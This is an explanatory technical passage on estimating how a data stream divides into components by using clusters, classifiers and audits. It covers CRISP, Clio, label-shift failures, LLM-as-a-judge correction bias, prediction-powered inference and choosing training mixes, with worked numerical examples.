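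CRISP clustered RedPajama-v2, a collection of web pages, after cutting it into windows of 1,024 tokens. It used k-means to split the windows into 64 clusters, then split each of those into 64, and so on for four levels. Placing a document in one of the 16.7 million clusters at the bottom level takes 256 comparisons with cluster centres, 64 at each level. A limit on cluster size during k-means kept the clusters roughly equal in size.

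Grangier and colleagues then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each and tested them on multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers many academic subjects, and ARC covers school science at two levels of difficulty. Half of each test's questions provided the histogram and the other half the score:

| Clusters | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary corpus) | 30.1% | 58.4% | 27.5% |
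| 64 | 31.2% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| 4,096 | 32.6% | 69.7% | 36.5% |
| 262,144 | 33.4% | 71.2% | 38.6% |
| 16.7 million | 30.8% | 62.3% | 33.8% |

Scores on all three tests peak at about 260,000 clusters. The gain on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, is small at 3.3 points, but the ARC gains are 11 to 13 points.

The best number of clusters is surprisingly high for such small samples. The MMLU histogram came from about 7,000 questions, so at least 97% of the 262,144 clusters received none. By the formula for equal clusters, such a histogram would be almost entirely wrong. It still worked, probably because exam questions concentrate in a small part of the corpus and because a question that lands in the cluster next to the right one still leads to similar documents. Overlap accuracy counts a move to a neighbouring cluster as the same error as a move to an unrelated one.

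At 16.7 million clusters, the sample of questions used to compute the histogram no longer represents the test. This was the only setting in which the model predicted the text of those questions better than the text of the held-out questions, a sign of overfitting. When Grangier and colleagues computed the histogram from fewer questions, accuracy fell because the cluster shares became less accurate.

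Grangier and colleagues also found direct evidence against the within-cluster assumption. If it held, a model would predict the reweighted corpus about as well as it predicts the MMLU questions, but the two measurements were far apart. They argue that training needs only a weaker condition, that whatever improves the model on a cluster's corpus documents also tends to improve it on the cluster's test items. This condition is not enough for a team that wants to describe its test data.

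The choice of embedding also affects the scores. An older method based on word counts scored lower than the neural embedding at every number of clusters, and its best result on MMLU was 31.6%, with 4,096 clusters. A newer neural embedding, GTE, helped most with 64 clusters, raising the easy ARC score from 65.2% to 67.8%.

These scores are only indirect evidence that the estimated shares were accurate, because different histograms can lead to similar scores. With 64 clusters, Grangier and colleagues also tried a method that sets the weights by comparing training signals from the corpus and the sample. It favoured similar clusters but produced a different histogram, and its MMLU score was 31.0% against 31.2%.

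### How few samples can be enough

CRISP trains a new model for every histogram, so finding out how many samples a histogram needs takes a lot of compute. *Soup-of-Experts* (Ablin, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining by training 128 sets of parameters and one shared set together, along with a small network that turns any histogram into weights for adding them up. The sum is an ordinary, ready-to-use model with 110 million parameters.

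The experiments used 4,096 clusters and 16 target domains, including patents, court opinions, e-mails and source code. On average, using the cluster histogram of only three samples gave a model as good as one trained on the ordinary corpus mix. More samples improved the model further, but the gains levelled off at between 100 and 1,000 samples.

A thousand samples spread evenly over 4,096 clusters would give a very poor histogram, so this result depends on the domains being narrow. Three patents are enough to rule out most clusters. The method may also suit sparse histograms, because its training used only mixes of four randomly chosen clusters. The three-sample result comes from an easy test, since the ordinary corpus contains little text like a patent. A team with a broad mix of messages would probably need many more samples, as the C4 row in the table of effective clusters suggests.

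*CLIVO* (2026) learns how much to take from each cluster from the model's results on validation examples, instead of copying a histogram. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on a whole corpus, makes 16 copies and continues training each copy on one of 16 clusters. A new text goes to the copy whose cluster centre is nearest to the text's opening passage. The cluster histogram gives each copy's share of the traffic, and with so few clusters, 1,000 requests are enough to estimate it with a shortfall of about 5%.

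### Giving the clusters names

The team with the chat messages wants to know how many are about code, and "cluster 17" does not answer that. The simplest solution is to read a few messages from each cluster and give the whole cluster a name. It is more accurate to label a sample from each cluster and add up the results:

share of code = Σ_c h_c a_c

where a_c is the fraction of cluster c's labelled messages that are about code. Suppose there are three clusters:

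| Cluster | Share of messages | Code within the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 30% | 90% |
| Schoolwork | 50% | 4% |
| Spreadsheets and data | 20% | 20% |

Naming whole clusters would put code at 30%. The formula gives 27% + 2% + 4% = 33%, which is the true share.

Clusters also reduce the number of labels needed. To estimate 33% with a standard error of 1 point, the team would have to label about 2,200 messages drawn from the whole set. If it divides the labels among the clusters in proportion to their size, it needs only about 780, because most of the variation is between clusters, whose sizes it already knows. The labelled messages must come from the test data, because an estimate based on labels from the corpus would again depend on the within-cluster assumption.

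*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) labels whole clusters of conversations by topic. It uses the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected in four countries. For each country, k-means grouped the conversations into 500 clusters based on their first ten exchanges, and a second algorithm merged the most similar clusters. A judge then read ten conversations from each cluster to check that they belonged together and fitted the label. When a cluster failed, its conversations moved to the most similar remaining topic, provided it was similar enough. This left 36 to 53 topics per country.

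Ten conversations are a weak check on a cluster, because even if all ten fit, up to 26% of the cluster could still be something else. The topics also cover only 91% to 95% of conversations. The rest are typically very short, off-topic, in several languages, or contain a lot of code. If a topic makes up 20% of the covered conversations and coverage is 91%, its share of all conversations could be anything from 18% to 27%. Topics that the clustering handles badly, such as code, are the most likely to have conversations left out.

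### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses clusters to study conversations that its staff should not read. A language model first summarises each conversation without private details, for example by stating its overall topic. The system then embeds the summaries and runs k-means, often with thousands of clusters. Another model names each cluster from a sample of its summaries and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. What the clusters mean depends on the question put to the summarising model. A question about topic puts a Hindi and an English question about Python in the same cluster, while a question about the user's prompting style might separate them.

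Web and mobile app development was the largest top-level category in a million Claude.ai conversations, accounting for more than 10% of them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the summaries.

In a test of its estimated shares on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, generated from a known list of categories, Clio assigned 94% to the right top-level category, against 5% for random guessing. The overlap accuracy of the shares was therefore at least 94%. In manual checks of randomly chosen real conversations, 93% of the summaries, 99% of the cluster assignments and 95% of the hierarchy assignments were right. If these errors were independent and each put a conversation in the wrong place, about 87% of conversations would end up in the right category.

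The artificial test is easier than real use in two ways. Each artificial conversation had one category, whereas on real data Clio failed mainly when long conversations covered several topics and the summary left some out. The test also measured how well Clio sorted conversations into existing categories. In real use, a model invents the categories, and a different hierarchy would give different shares. Tamkin and colleagues note that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so the size of one cluster can understate how common that behaviour is.

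Rare topics disappear almost entirely from the results. For privacy, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 chats as an example minimum. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that would remove every cluster below 0.05% of the total. K-means may also put conversations on a rare topic into the nearest large cluster instead of giving them their own. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio to find abuse, it switches off the minimum sizes and restricts who can see the results.

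These safeguards have no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) also clusters chatbot conversations with k-means but offers differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published result. It describes clusters only with keywords that several conversations share, so it also works better for common topics than for rare ones.

A team that wants to track each cluster's share over time should keep the cluster centres and names fixed. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuum, not separate groups, so the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. If the team reruns k-means each month, the boundaries move and the shares can change even when the traffic doesn't.

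### Recovering the components without any labels

K-means finds groups of nearby items, which need not match the components that produced the data. Components can overlap, and a single component can spread over several regions. Many different sets of components and shares would fit a single unlabelled sample equally well. Kanamori and colleagues prove that several samples with different shares can determine the components and their shares, if each component has two features that are independent within it.

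Suppose the team has messages from two months and two unknown components, A and B. Two features each appear in 80% of A's messages and 20% of B's. The features are independent within each component, so both appear in 64% of A's messages and 4% of B's. A makes up 70% of the messages in the first month and 40% in the second. The team can observe only that each feature appears in 62% of messages in the first month and 44% in the second, and that both appear in 46% and 28%, respectively.

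It can exaggerate the difference between the months by taking the first month's frequencies and adding t times the change from the second month to the first:

| t | Each feature | Both features | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 46% | 38.4% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 55% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| 1.2 | 83.6% | 67.6% | 69.9% |

The features are independent only at t = 1, where the combination contains only A, and at t = −2.33, where it contains only B and each feature appears in 20% of messages. Once the team knows both components, it can calculate A's share in each month. Each feature appears in 62% of messages in the first month, which requires a share of 70% for A, and in 44% in the second, which requires 40%.

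Four conditions make this work:

- There are at least as many samples as components, and the shares differ enough between them. Three months cannot separate three components if one month's mix is an average of the other two.
- Each component has at least one pair of features that are independent within it.
- The components differ enough in how often those features occur.
- No combination that includes a component with dependent features looks independent by coincidence.

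The method does not show which category each component represents, so the team would have to recognise A as code from its features, or know that one sample contains only code.

Small differences between the samples make the estimates unstable, as a small J does for the adjusted count. In the example, A equals twice the first month minus the second, which roughly doubles the sampling error. If A's share had changed only from 65% to 70%, A would equal seven times one month minus six times the other, which would multiply the sampling error by about nine.

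Kanamori and colleagues tested the method on measurements of individual cells from lymphoma samples. They mixed three known cell populations into three samples, each with 80% of one population and 10% of each of the others, and hid the labels. Averaged over ten runs, the method's estimated shares were typically off by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 for k-means. However, the average error doubled with a simpler rule for choosing among the candidate solutions, and a competing method, which first trains a classifier to predict which sample a cell came from, did slightly better than theirs. In a simulation with symmetric components, which violated the last of the four conditions, the method found false components, and checks on held-out data could not rule them out.

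## When the components themselves change between reference and test data

Nearly all the estimates so far take error rates from a reference set and rely on label shift, under which the same rates hold for the test data. Suppose the detector in the running example has a false-positive rate of 13% on the million messages, while the team still believes it is 10%. If 5% of the messages are code, the detector flags 0.8 × 5% + 0.13 × 95% = 16.35% of them. The adjusted count is (16.35 − 10) / 0.7 = 9.1%, nearly twice the true share.

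More data do not help. If the team treats its error rates as exact, going from 10,000 unlabelled messages to a million narrows the 95% interval from 8.0–10.1% to 9.0–9.2% but leaves it centred near 9.1%. A larger reference set would only measure the outdated 10% more precisely.

The general error follows from the formula for the count. If the true-positive rate on the test data is higher than the measured one by a, and the false-positive rate by b, the detector flags

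c = (TPR + a)·π + (FPR + b)·(1 − π) = FPR + J·π + a·π + b·(1 − π)

Subtracting FPR and dividing by J gives

π̂ − π = [a·π + b·(1 − π)] / J

In the example, a = 0 and b = 0.03, so the error is 0.03 × 0.95 / 0.7 = 4.1 percentage points. The formula doesn't depend on the sample sizes n and m, so more data does not reduce this error. For a component with a 5% share, a one-point change in the false-positive rate causes 19 times as much error as a one-point change in the true-positive rate.

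Dividing by J magnifies this error just as it magnifies sampling noise. The table shows the estimate for a true share of 5% when every detector's false-positive rate rises by 3 percentage points, and when it rises by 30% of its old value, for example from 10% to 13%.

| TPR and FPR | J | Estimate if FPR rises by 3 points | Estimate if FPR rises by three tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 1% | 0.79 | 8.6% | 5.4% |
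| 95% and 5% | 0.90 | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| 80% and 10% | 0.70 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 19.3% | 62% |

A change in the false-positive rate can also distort trends. A constant rate cancels out when the team compares two weeks, but if the running detector's rate rises by one point between them, the estimated share of code rises by about 1.4 points even if the true share hasn't changed.

### Why error rates change

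A code detector trained on GitHub files has seen long, complete programs, while chat users paste a few lines with a question. The detector will probably miss more code in chats than on GitHub, and it may mistake spreadsheet formulas for code if its reference set had none. A Hindi detector trained on news in Devanagari script has the same problem with users who write Hindi in Latin letters or switch to English mid-sentence. Slang also changes, so an insult detector trained on old comments misses new insults.

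The error rates can change even if people write each kind of message as before. Suppose 10% of the messages that are not code are technical questions, and the detector wrongly flags 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Its false-positive rate is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. If technical questions grow to 16% of the non-code messages, the rate rises to 13%, as in the example above.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls this local covariate shift and gives the example of biologists who count plankton in broad groups, where a group often grows because one species in it has become more common. If the biologists had reference examples for each species, the change would be ordinary label shift. Likewise, the team can make technical questions a separate component if it has labelled examples of them and the classifier can tell them from code.

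### How the estimators degrade

González and colleagues tested six methods on Amazon reviews, where the task was to estimate the share of positive reviews. They trained a simple classifier on 5,000 reviews, half of them positive, and applied each method to samples of 500. To change the components, they trained on book reviews and tested on reviews of electronics. The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points:

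| Method | Positive share falls to 25%, same products | Books to electronics, share stays at 50% | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 7.7 | 7.0 | 19.4 |
| Average of probabilities | 10.2 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| Adjusted count | 1.8 | 9.0 | 16.8 |
| Soft adjusted count | 1.7 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Score histograms | 1.7 | 15.5 | 20.3 |
| EM | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.4 |

Under label shift (first column), the four corrected estimates are far better than the two uncorrected ones. When only the products change, the corrected estimates are worse than the uncorrected ones, because they attribute the change in the scores to a change in the share. When both change, every method is off by at least 12 points. Replacing all the books with electronics is an extreme test, however, and a correction can still help when the components change moderately. When the proportion of books changed by 50 points instead of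 100, EM was off by 2.3 points at a true share of 25%, compared with 9.7 for the raw count.

In another experiment, González and colleagues varied only the number of positive book reviews. The corrections became less accurate, and the raw count improved by accident. As positive book reviews became rarer, the remaining positive reviews were mostly about electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and these misses offset its usual overcount. They also changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive, and every method got worse. They conclude that no general method can reliably identify which type of shift has occurred.

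Instead of label shift, a team could assume that the calibration curve stays the same in the test data. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) uses this curve, which gives the probability that an item with a certain score belongs to the component. Under this assumption, the team can average the probabilities over the test items without any correction. For the running detector, 89% of flagged reference messages are code, and so are 18% of the unflagged ones. The detector flags 13.5% of the test messages, so the estimate is 0.135 × 0.89 + 0.865 × 0.18 ≈ 28%, compared with 5% from the adjusted count. The team made half its reference messages code for convenience, so here the curve cannot stay the same and 28% is wrong. If the reference data came from last month's traffic, it would be harder to choose between the two assumptions.

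The covariate shift assumption may also fail once a classifier has reduced each message to a label. According to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), items cannot in general be simplified under covariate shift. Even if the probability that a given message is code never changes, the proportion of code among flagged messages depends on which messages arrive.

### Test data from one part of a network

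Damke and Hüllermeier study this problem in networks, such as papers linked by citations. Papers tend to cite others on the same topic, so a biology paper surrounded by chemistry papers is harder to classify than a typical biology paper. Error rates measured across the whole network therefore do not hold in the chemistry neighbourhood. Their remedy is to measure the rates again with weights. Each reference paper counts more if it is closer to the test papers in the network:

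weighted rate = (sum of the weights of component k's papers that get label j) / (sum of the weights of all component k's papers)

They call this structural importance sampling and apply it both to the adjusted count and to the density method from the section on probabilities. Their test sets contained 100 papers each. For one kind of test set they fixed the shares and sampled at random within each topic, which satisfies label shift. For another they followed short random walks along the citations. These are the mean absolute errors, in percentage points per topic, with one of the four classifiers they tried:

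| Method | CoraML, label shift | CoraML, random walks | PubMed, label shift | PubMed, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Soft adjusted count | 2.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Density method | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Density method with weights | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

On PubMed, the random walks make the corrected estimates about six times worse, and the uncorrected average is more accurate than all of them. The weights help on both datasets, and the weighted density method has the best average rank across the five networks, but it recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to the shift. Overly strict weights also make the estimates worse, because only a few reference papers then count and the measured rates become noisy.

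### One set of error rates for two models

Label shift can also fail when researchers reuse a judge's error rates for several language models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests this on multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions were used to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to estimate accuracy. In the shared version, the error rates came only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one without labels.

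The results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, are medians over many redraws of the data, so the last column can differ slightly from the difference between the other two:

| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw count | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
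| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

Gemma is the better model, but the shared correction puts it 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and 60% of Qwen's wrong answers compared with 65% of Gemma's. With a = −0.242, b = 0.047 and J = 0.383, the error formula implies that Gemma's estimate should be about 46 points too low. It is actually 52 points too low, and sampling error can account for the difference.

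Using separate error rates for each model removes the false confidence but leaves an interval from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference gives the correct direction, but the size it estimates is off by a factor of three.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the values differ. In biology they were 0.09 and 0.38, a clear warning against using a shared correction. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead. One reason the check can fail is that J can stay the same while both error rates change. If the true and false positive rates of the detector in our running example rise from 80% and 10% to 83% and 13%, J is still 0.7, but the adjusted count is 4.3 points too high. The two rates therefore need separate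 checks.

### Checking whether any mix fits

If label shift holds, some mix of the reference components must reproduce the distribution of outputs in the test data. *Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) turns this into a statistical test. It finds the mix closest to the test distribution, then simulates data under label shift to see how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large.

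The detector with four outputs from the section on probabilities shows how a violation comes to light. Suppose a quarter of the test messages belong to A, but B's messages have changed and now give the four outputs 5%, 25%, 35% and 35% of the time, instead of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%:

| Output | Share of test messages | Share of A that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 16.25% | 25% |
| High | 26.25% | 75% |
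| Low | 30% | 0% |
| Very low | 27.5% | 50% |

No single share fits all four rows, so something other than the mix has changed. With only two outputs, the check is almost useless. For the detector in the running example, any counted share between 10% and 80% corresponds to a valid share of code, so the check does not flag the 16.35% in the first example.

More outputs do not help detect a change in the components that looks like a change in the mix. If a tenth of B's messages start to look like typical A messages, an A share of 32.5% reproduces the test distribution perfectly, although the true share is still 25%. With a million messages, the test will reject label shift for changes too small to matter, so the team should also look at the size of the misfit.

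### Comparing two classifiers

Under label shift, adjusted counts from two classifiers estimate the same share. Suppose a second detector still has its old rates of 95% and 5%. It flags 9.5% of the messages, so its adjusted count is 5%, against 9.1% for the running detector. With 1,000 labelled messages of each kind per detector, sampling error would typically make the two differ by about 1.5 points. A gap of 4.1 points therefore suggests that at least one set of error rates is out of date, but not which one.

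Agreement between classifiers can be misleading because they can fail in the same way, especially if they share training data. In the biology example, the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted far fewer of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's. With the shared correction, its estimates put Gemma 3 behind by 22 points, so both judges produced confident estimates that were wrong in the same direction. The check is more informative when the classifiers use different evidence, as when one detects code from punctuation and the other from an embedding of the whole message.

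### A small hand audit

People can also read a random sample of the test messages. If they find 10 code messages among 200, a 95% interval for the share runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, which just excludes the estimate of 9.1%. A sample of 50 would be too small to distinguish a true share of 5% from one of 9.1%, because they would expect to find two or three code messages in the first case and four or five in the second.

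Fifty labels are more useful if they all go to flagged messages. If the estimate of 9.1% were right, 44% of the flagged messages would be code, or about 22 out of 50. The real proportion is 4 / 16.35 = 24%, or about 12 out of 50, which is nearly three standard errors lower.

But auditing only the flagged messages gives almost no information about missed code. Suppose the false-positive rate is still 10% and the true-positive rate has dropped from 80% to 40%. The detector flags 11.5% of messages and the adjusted count is 2.1%, less than half the true share of 5%. The team would expect 15% of the flagged messages to be code and would find 17%, so the audit would appear to confirm the estimate. Only a sample that includes unflagged messages can reveal this error, and it has to be large because code is rare among them. Any audit is also subject to its readers' mistakes and applies only to the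 period it covers.

Repeated audits show how far off the estimate usually is. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) uses these past errors to correct the estimate and widen its interval. Suppose the adjusted count was off by +1, +3, −1, +2 and 0 points in five past months, and the audits were large enough to have little error of their own. The average error is 1 point and the variance is 2. A new estimate of 9% is then corrected to 8%, and its 95% interval extends at least 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points either side, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

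Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues at Meta tried this on comments from 25 online publications, using a classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments. The classifier's 95% intervals overlapped with those from human labels for 64% of publications before the adjustment and 96% after it. Overlap is a weaker test than containing the true share, and the adjusted intervals were 1.3 times as wide as those from human labels. The method also cannot account for a change unlike any in its history, and five months is a very short history. For short histories, they repeat the calculation on random redraws of the past periods.

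### Combining the audit with the detector

If people have already labelled a random part of the test messages, the team can use prediction-powered inference. This method starts from the share of code among the labelled messages and adds λ times the difference between the shares the detector flags in the unlabelled and labelled messages. The team doesn't need to know the detector's error rates. Both sets come from the same stream, so a false-positive rate of 13% raises both flagged shares equally on average, and the difference between them averages zero. For example, if 16 of 400 labelled messages are code (4%), and the detector flags 15% of those 400 and 16.35% of the million unlabelled messages, then with λ = 0.28 the estimate is 4% + 0.28 × 1.35% = 4.4%.

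The plain version, with λ = 1, takes the counted share in the unlabelled data and subtracts the detector's average overcount among the labelled items. For the running detector at a 5% share, 9.5% of messages are false alarms, which each add 1 to the overcount, and 1% are misses, which each subtract 1. With unlimited unlabelled data, the variance per label is

0.095 + 0.01 − (0.095 − 0.01)² = 0.098

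The labels alone have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 per label, which is why the plain version needs twice as many labels. The detector raises far more false alarms than there are code messages, and the plain version gives its output full weight.

The tuned version uses the best λ, which is J·π(1 − π) / (c(1 − c)) = 0.03325 / 0.1168 = 0.28. Its variance is 0.0475 − 0.03325² / 0.1168 = 0.038, which gives the saving of a fifth mentioned earlier. If the false-positive rate rises to 13% and the team keeps λ = 0.28, the estimate is still unbiased and the saving is about 15%. The team therefore needs only a few more labels when λ is outdated, but the adjusted count is off by 4.1 points when its error rate is outdated.

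This protection depends on drawing the labelled items at random from the test data. In simulations by Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues, the labels came from other domains, where the classifier's errors were different. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate and so contained the true share less often.

### Prediction-powered inference against the Rogan–Gladen correction

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, from January 2026, compares these estimates with the adjusted count (the Rogan–Gladen correction) when all use the same random labels. It proves that, for large samples, the plain version of prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the adjusted count unless the judge is perfect. With two possible labels, the tuned version has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach without further assumptions, and maximum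 likelihood matches it. For the detector in the running example at a 5% share, the adjusted count has a variance of 0.191 per label, about twice that of the plain version and five times that of the tuned one.

A result in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows why. If the labelled items have a different mix from the test data, the prediction-powered formula is unbiased only with λ = 1/J, which makes it equal to the adjusted count. For the running detector, 1/J is 1.43, five times the best λ for random labels. In the balanced reference set, 50% of messages are code and the detector flags 45%. When the detector flags 13.5% of the test messages, the formula gives 50% + 1.43 × (13.5% − 45%) = 5%. The adjusted count therefore relies on the detector to move the estimate from 50% to 5%, whereas random labels from the test data already give an estimate near the true share, which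 the detector only has to refine.

The January paper also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Estimate | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27 to 30 |
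| Plain prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Adjusted count | 76 to 96 |

The adjusted count's intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. The raw count's intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, an estimate from the labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near one half, its 90% interval would be about 23 to 26 points wide, no wider than the best in the table. Both judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information.

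## What a wrong estimate of the shares costs

Estimates with such wide intervals can easily be off by ten percentage points. Whether an error of that size matters depends on what the team does with the shares.

### Reported shares and weighted scores

If the team publishes the share itself, the published figure is off by the full error of the estimate.

A weighted benchmark score is less sensitive. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of code questions correctly and 50% of all others. If the true share of code is 20%, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%. With an estimated share of 30%, the score comes out at 62%. The 10-point error in the share moves the score by 4 points, because the two accuracies are 40 points apart. With more components, the error in the score is at most

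(highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) × (1 − overlap accuracy)

For thirty topics with accuracies between 60% and 80%, an overlap accuracy of 90% keeps the score within 2 points of the truth.

Small errors can still reverse a ranking. Suppose a second assistant gets 70% of code questions and 60% of the others right. If the true share of code is 30%, it beats the first assistant by 63% to 62%, but an estimate of 40% would put the first assistant ahead by 66% to 64%. The ranking changes when the share of code passes one third, so the team should check whether the interval around its estimate contains that value. If one assistant is better on every component, no error in the shares can reverse the order.

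### Predictions corrected with the estimated shares

The team can also use the shares to correct the classifier's probabilities for single messages, by re-weighting them as EM does. If the true share of code is 20%, a message flagged by the detector in the running example has a 67% chance of being code, and an unflagged message has a 5.3% chance. If the team estimated the share at 30%, it would calculate these chances as 77% and 8.7%.

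Log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, measures the damage. The true mix produces component k together with message x with probability π_k p_k(x). The team's corrected predictions would be right if that probability were π̂_k p_k(x). The average logarithm of the ratio between the two is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and p_k(x) cancels:

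KL(π‖π̂) = Σ_k π_k log(π_k / π̂_k)

The probability of a message and its component together is the probability of the message times the probability of the component given the message. The divergence KL(π‖π̂) is therefore the sum of the extra log loss in predicting which messages arrive and the extra log loss in predicting their components. Neither part can be negative, so the extra log loss of the corrected predictions is at most KL(π‖π̂). This holds under label shift if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated.

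In the example the divergence is 0.026, of which the component predictions account for 0.014. For comparison, someone who knew the true shares but saw no messages would have a log loss of 0.50. The component predictions account for none of the divergence when the classifier is perfect, because the message alone determines the component, and for all of it when the classifier is useless. Wrong shares therefore do the most harm when the classifier is weak, which is also when the shares are hardest to estimate.

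For small errors, the divergence is roughly half of Σ (π̂_k − π_k)² / π_k, so it grows with the square of the error. An estimate of 40% gives a divergence of 0.092, between three and four times that of an estimate of 30%.

### The best mix for training

The shares can also guide the choice of training data. Write h_k for the share of the training data that comes from component k. Suppose the total amount is fixed and the loss on each component falls as a power of its own data, h_k^(−β). The overall test loss is the average over components, weighted by their test shares:

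L(h) = Σ_k π_k h_k^(−β)

At the best mix, moving a little training data from one component to another must bring no gain. A little more data for component k lowers the loss at the rate β π_k h_k^(−β−1), so this rate must be the same for every component. Solving for h_k gives

h_k ∝ π_k^(1/(1+β))

The exponent is below 1, so the best training mix is more even than the test mix. With test shares of 80% and 20% and β = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3 and the best training shares are 71.6% and 28.4%. The rarer component gets more than its test share because the model has fewer documents from it to train on, so each extra one helps more.

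*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for groups of people in training data and traces the general problem to survey designs from 1934. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a history exam that is 90% European and 10% Chinese. If the error on each topic is inversely proportional to the hours spent on it, a student should spend 75% of the time on European history. This lowers the error rate to 1.6%, from 2.0% when study time is split 90/10 like the exam. If learning is slower, with β = 0.5, the best split is 81% to 19%, and the error rate falls only from 12.65% to 12.29%. With one common component, 99 equally rare ones and β = 0.28, the best mix needs up to about a quarter less training data.

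They also prove that matching the training mix to the test mix is suboptimal for all but a negligible set of test mixes, provided there are three or more components, training on one component doesn't help with the others, and at least one learning curve isn't flat. CRISP, which matches its training mix to the cluster histogram of a small sample, therefore probably doesn't use the best mix, though the gain from a better one may be small.

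Medvedev and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model with about 50 million parameters that had to apply chains of 10 to 50 invented functions to a digit. Some functions came up far more often than others. When 30% of the training text was replaced with single-function examples, with every function equally common, the model reached the same error with about 2.5 times fewer tokens. This probably overstates the effect of the proportions, since single-function examples are also easier to learn from than long chains.

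### What a wrong estimate costs in training

The table applies the formula to wrong estimates when the true shares are 80% and 20% and β is 0.5. The last column shows how much extra training data would bring the loss back to its best value.

| Estimated share of the rarer component | Its training share | Extra loss | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 34% | 79% |
| 5% | 12.3% | 7.8% | 16% |
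| 10% | 18.8% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 20% (correct) | 28.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 43.3% | 3.4% | 7.0% |

Training on exactly the test shares, 80% and 20%, adds 1.6% to the loss. A team that uses the formula but overestimates the rarer component's share by 10 points therefore does better than one that knows the exact shares and trains on them. Underestimating that share raises the loss more than overestimating it, because the loss climbs steeply as a component's data become scarce. These percentages refer only to the loss that more data can remove. Real models also have a loss that no amount of data removes, so their total loss rises by a smaller percentage.

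Near the best mix, the extra loss as a fraction of the minimum is about

β(1 + β)/2 · Σ_k (h_k − h*_k)² / h*_k

where h* is the best mix. Small errors are cheap because the cost grows with their square. The formula also shrinks them, since a 10-point error in the estimated share moves the training share by only 7.8 points.

Medvedev and colleagues suggest estimating the shares with crude classifiers or clusters and say that "a bit of an error on the proportions is fine". They don't give a limit, but the running detector example shows how much error is tolerable. At a true share of 5%, putting an adjusted count that is too high by its standard error of 1.3 points into the formula carries a penalty of about 0.1%. Putting in the raw count of 13.5% carries a penalty of 2.4%, which is still less than the 3.6% for copying the exact test shares. Using the raw count directly as the training share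 carries a penalty of less than 0.1%, but only by luck, because false alarms happen to inflate a rare component about as much as the formula does. The strict detector, with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, counts 3.45%, and training on that share carries a penalty of 6.8%.

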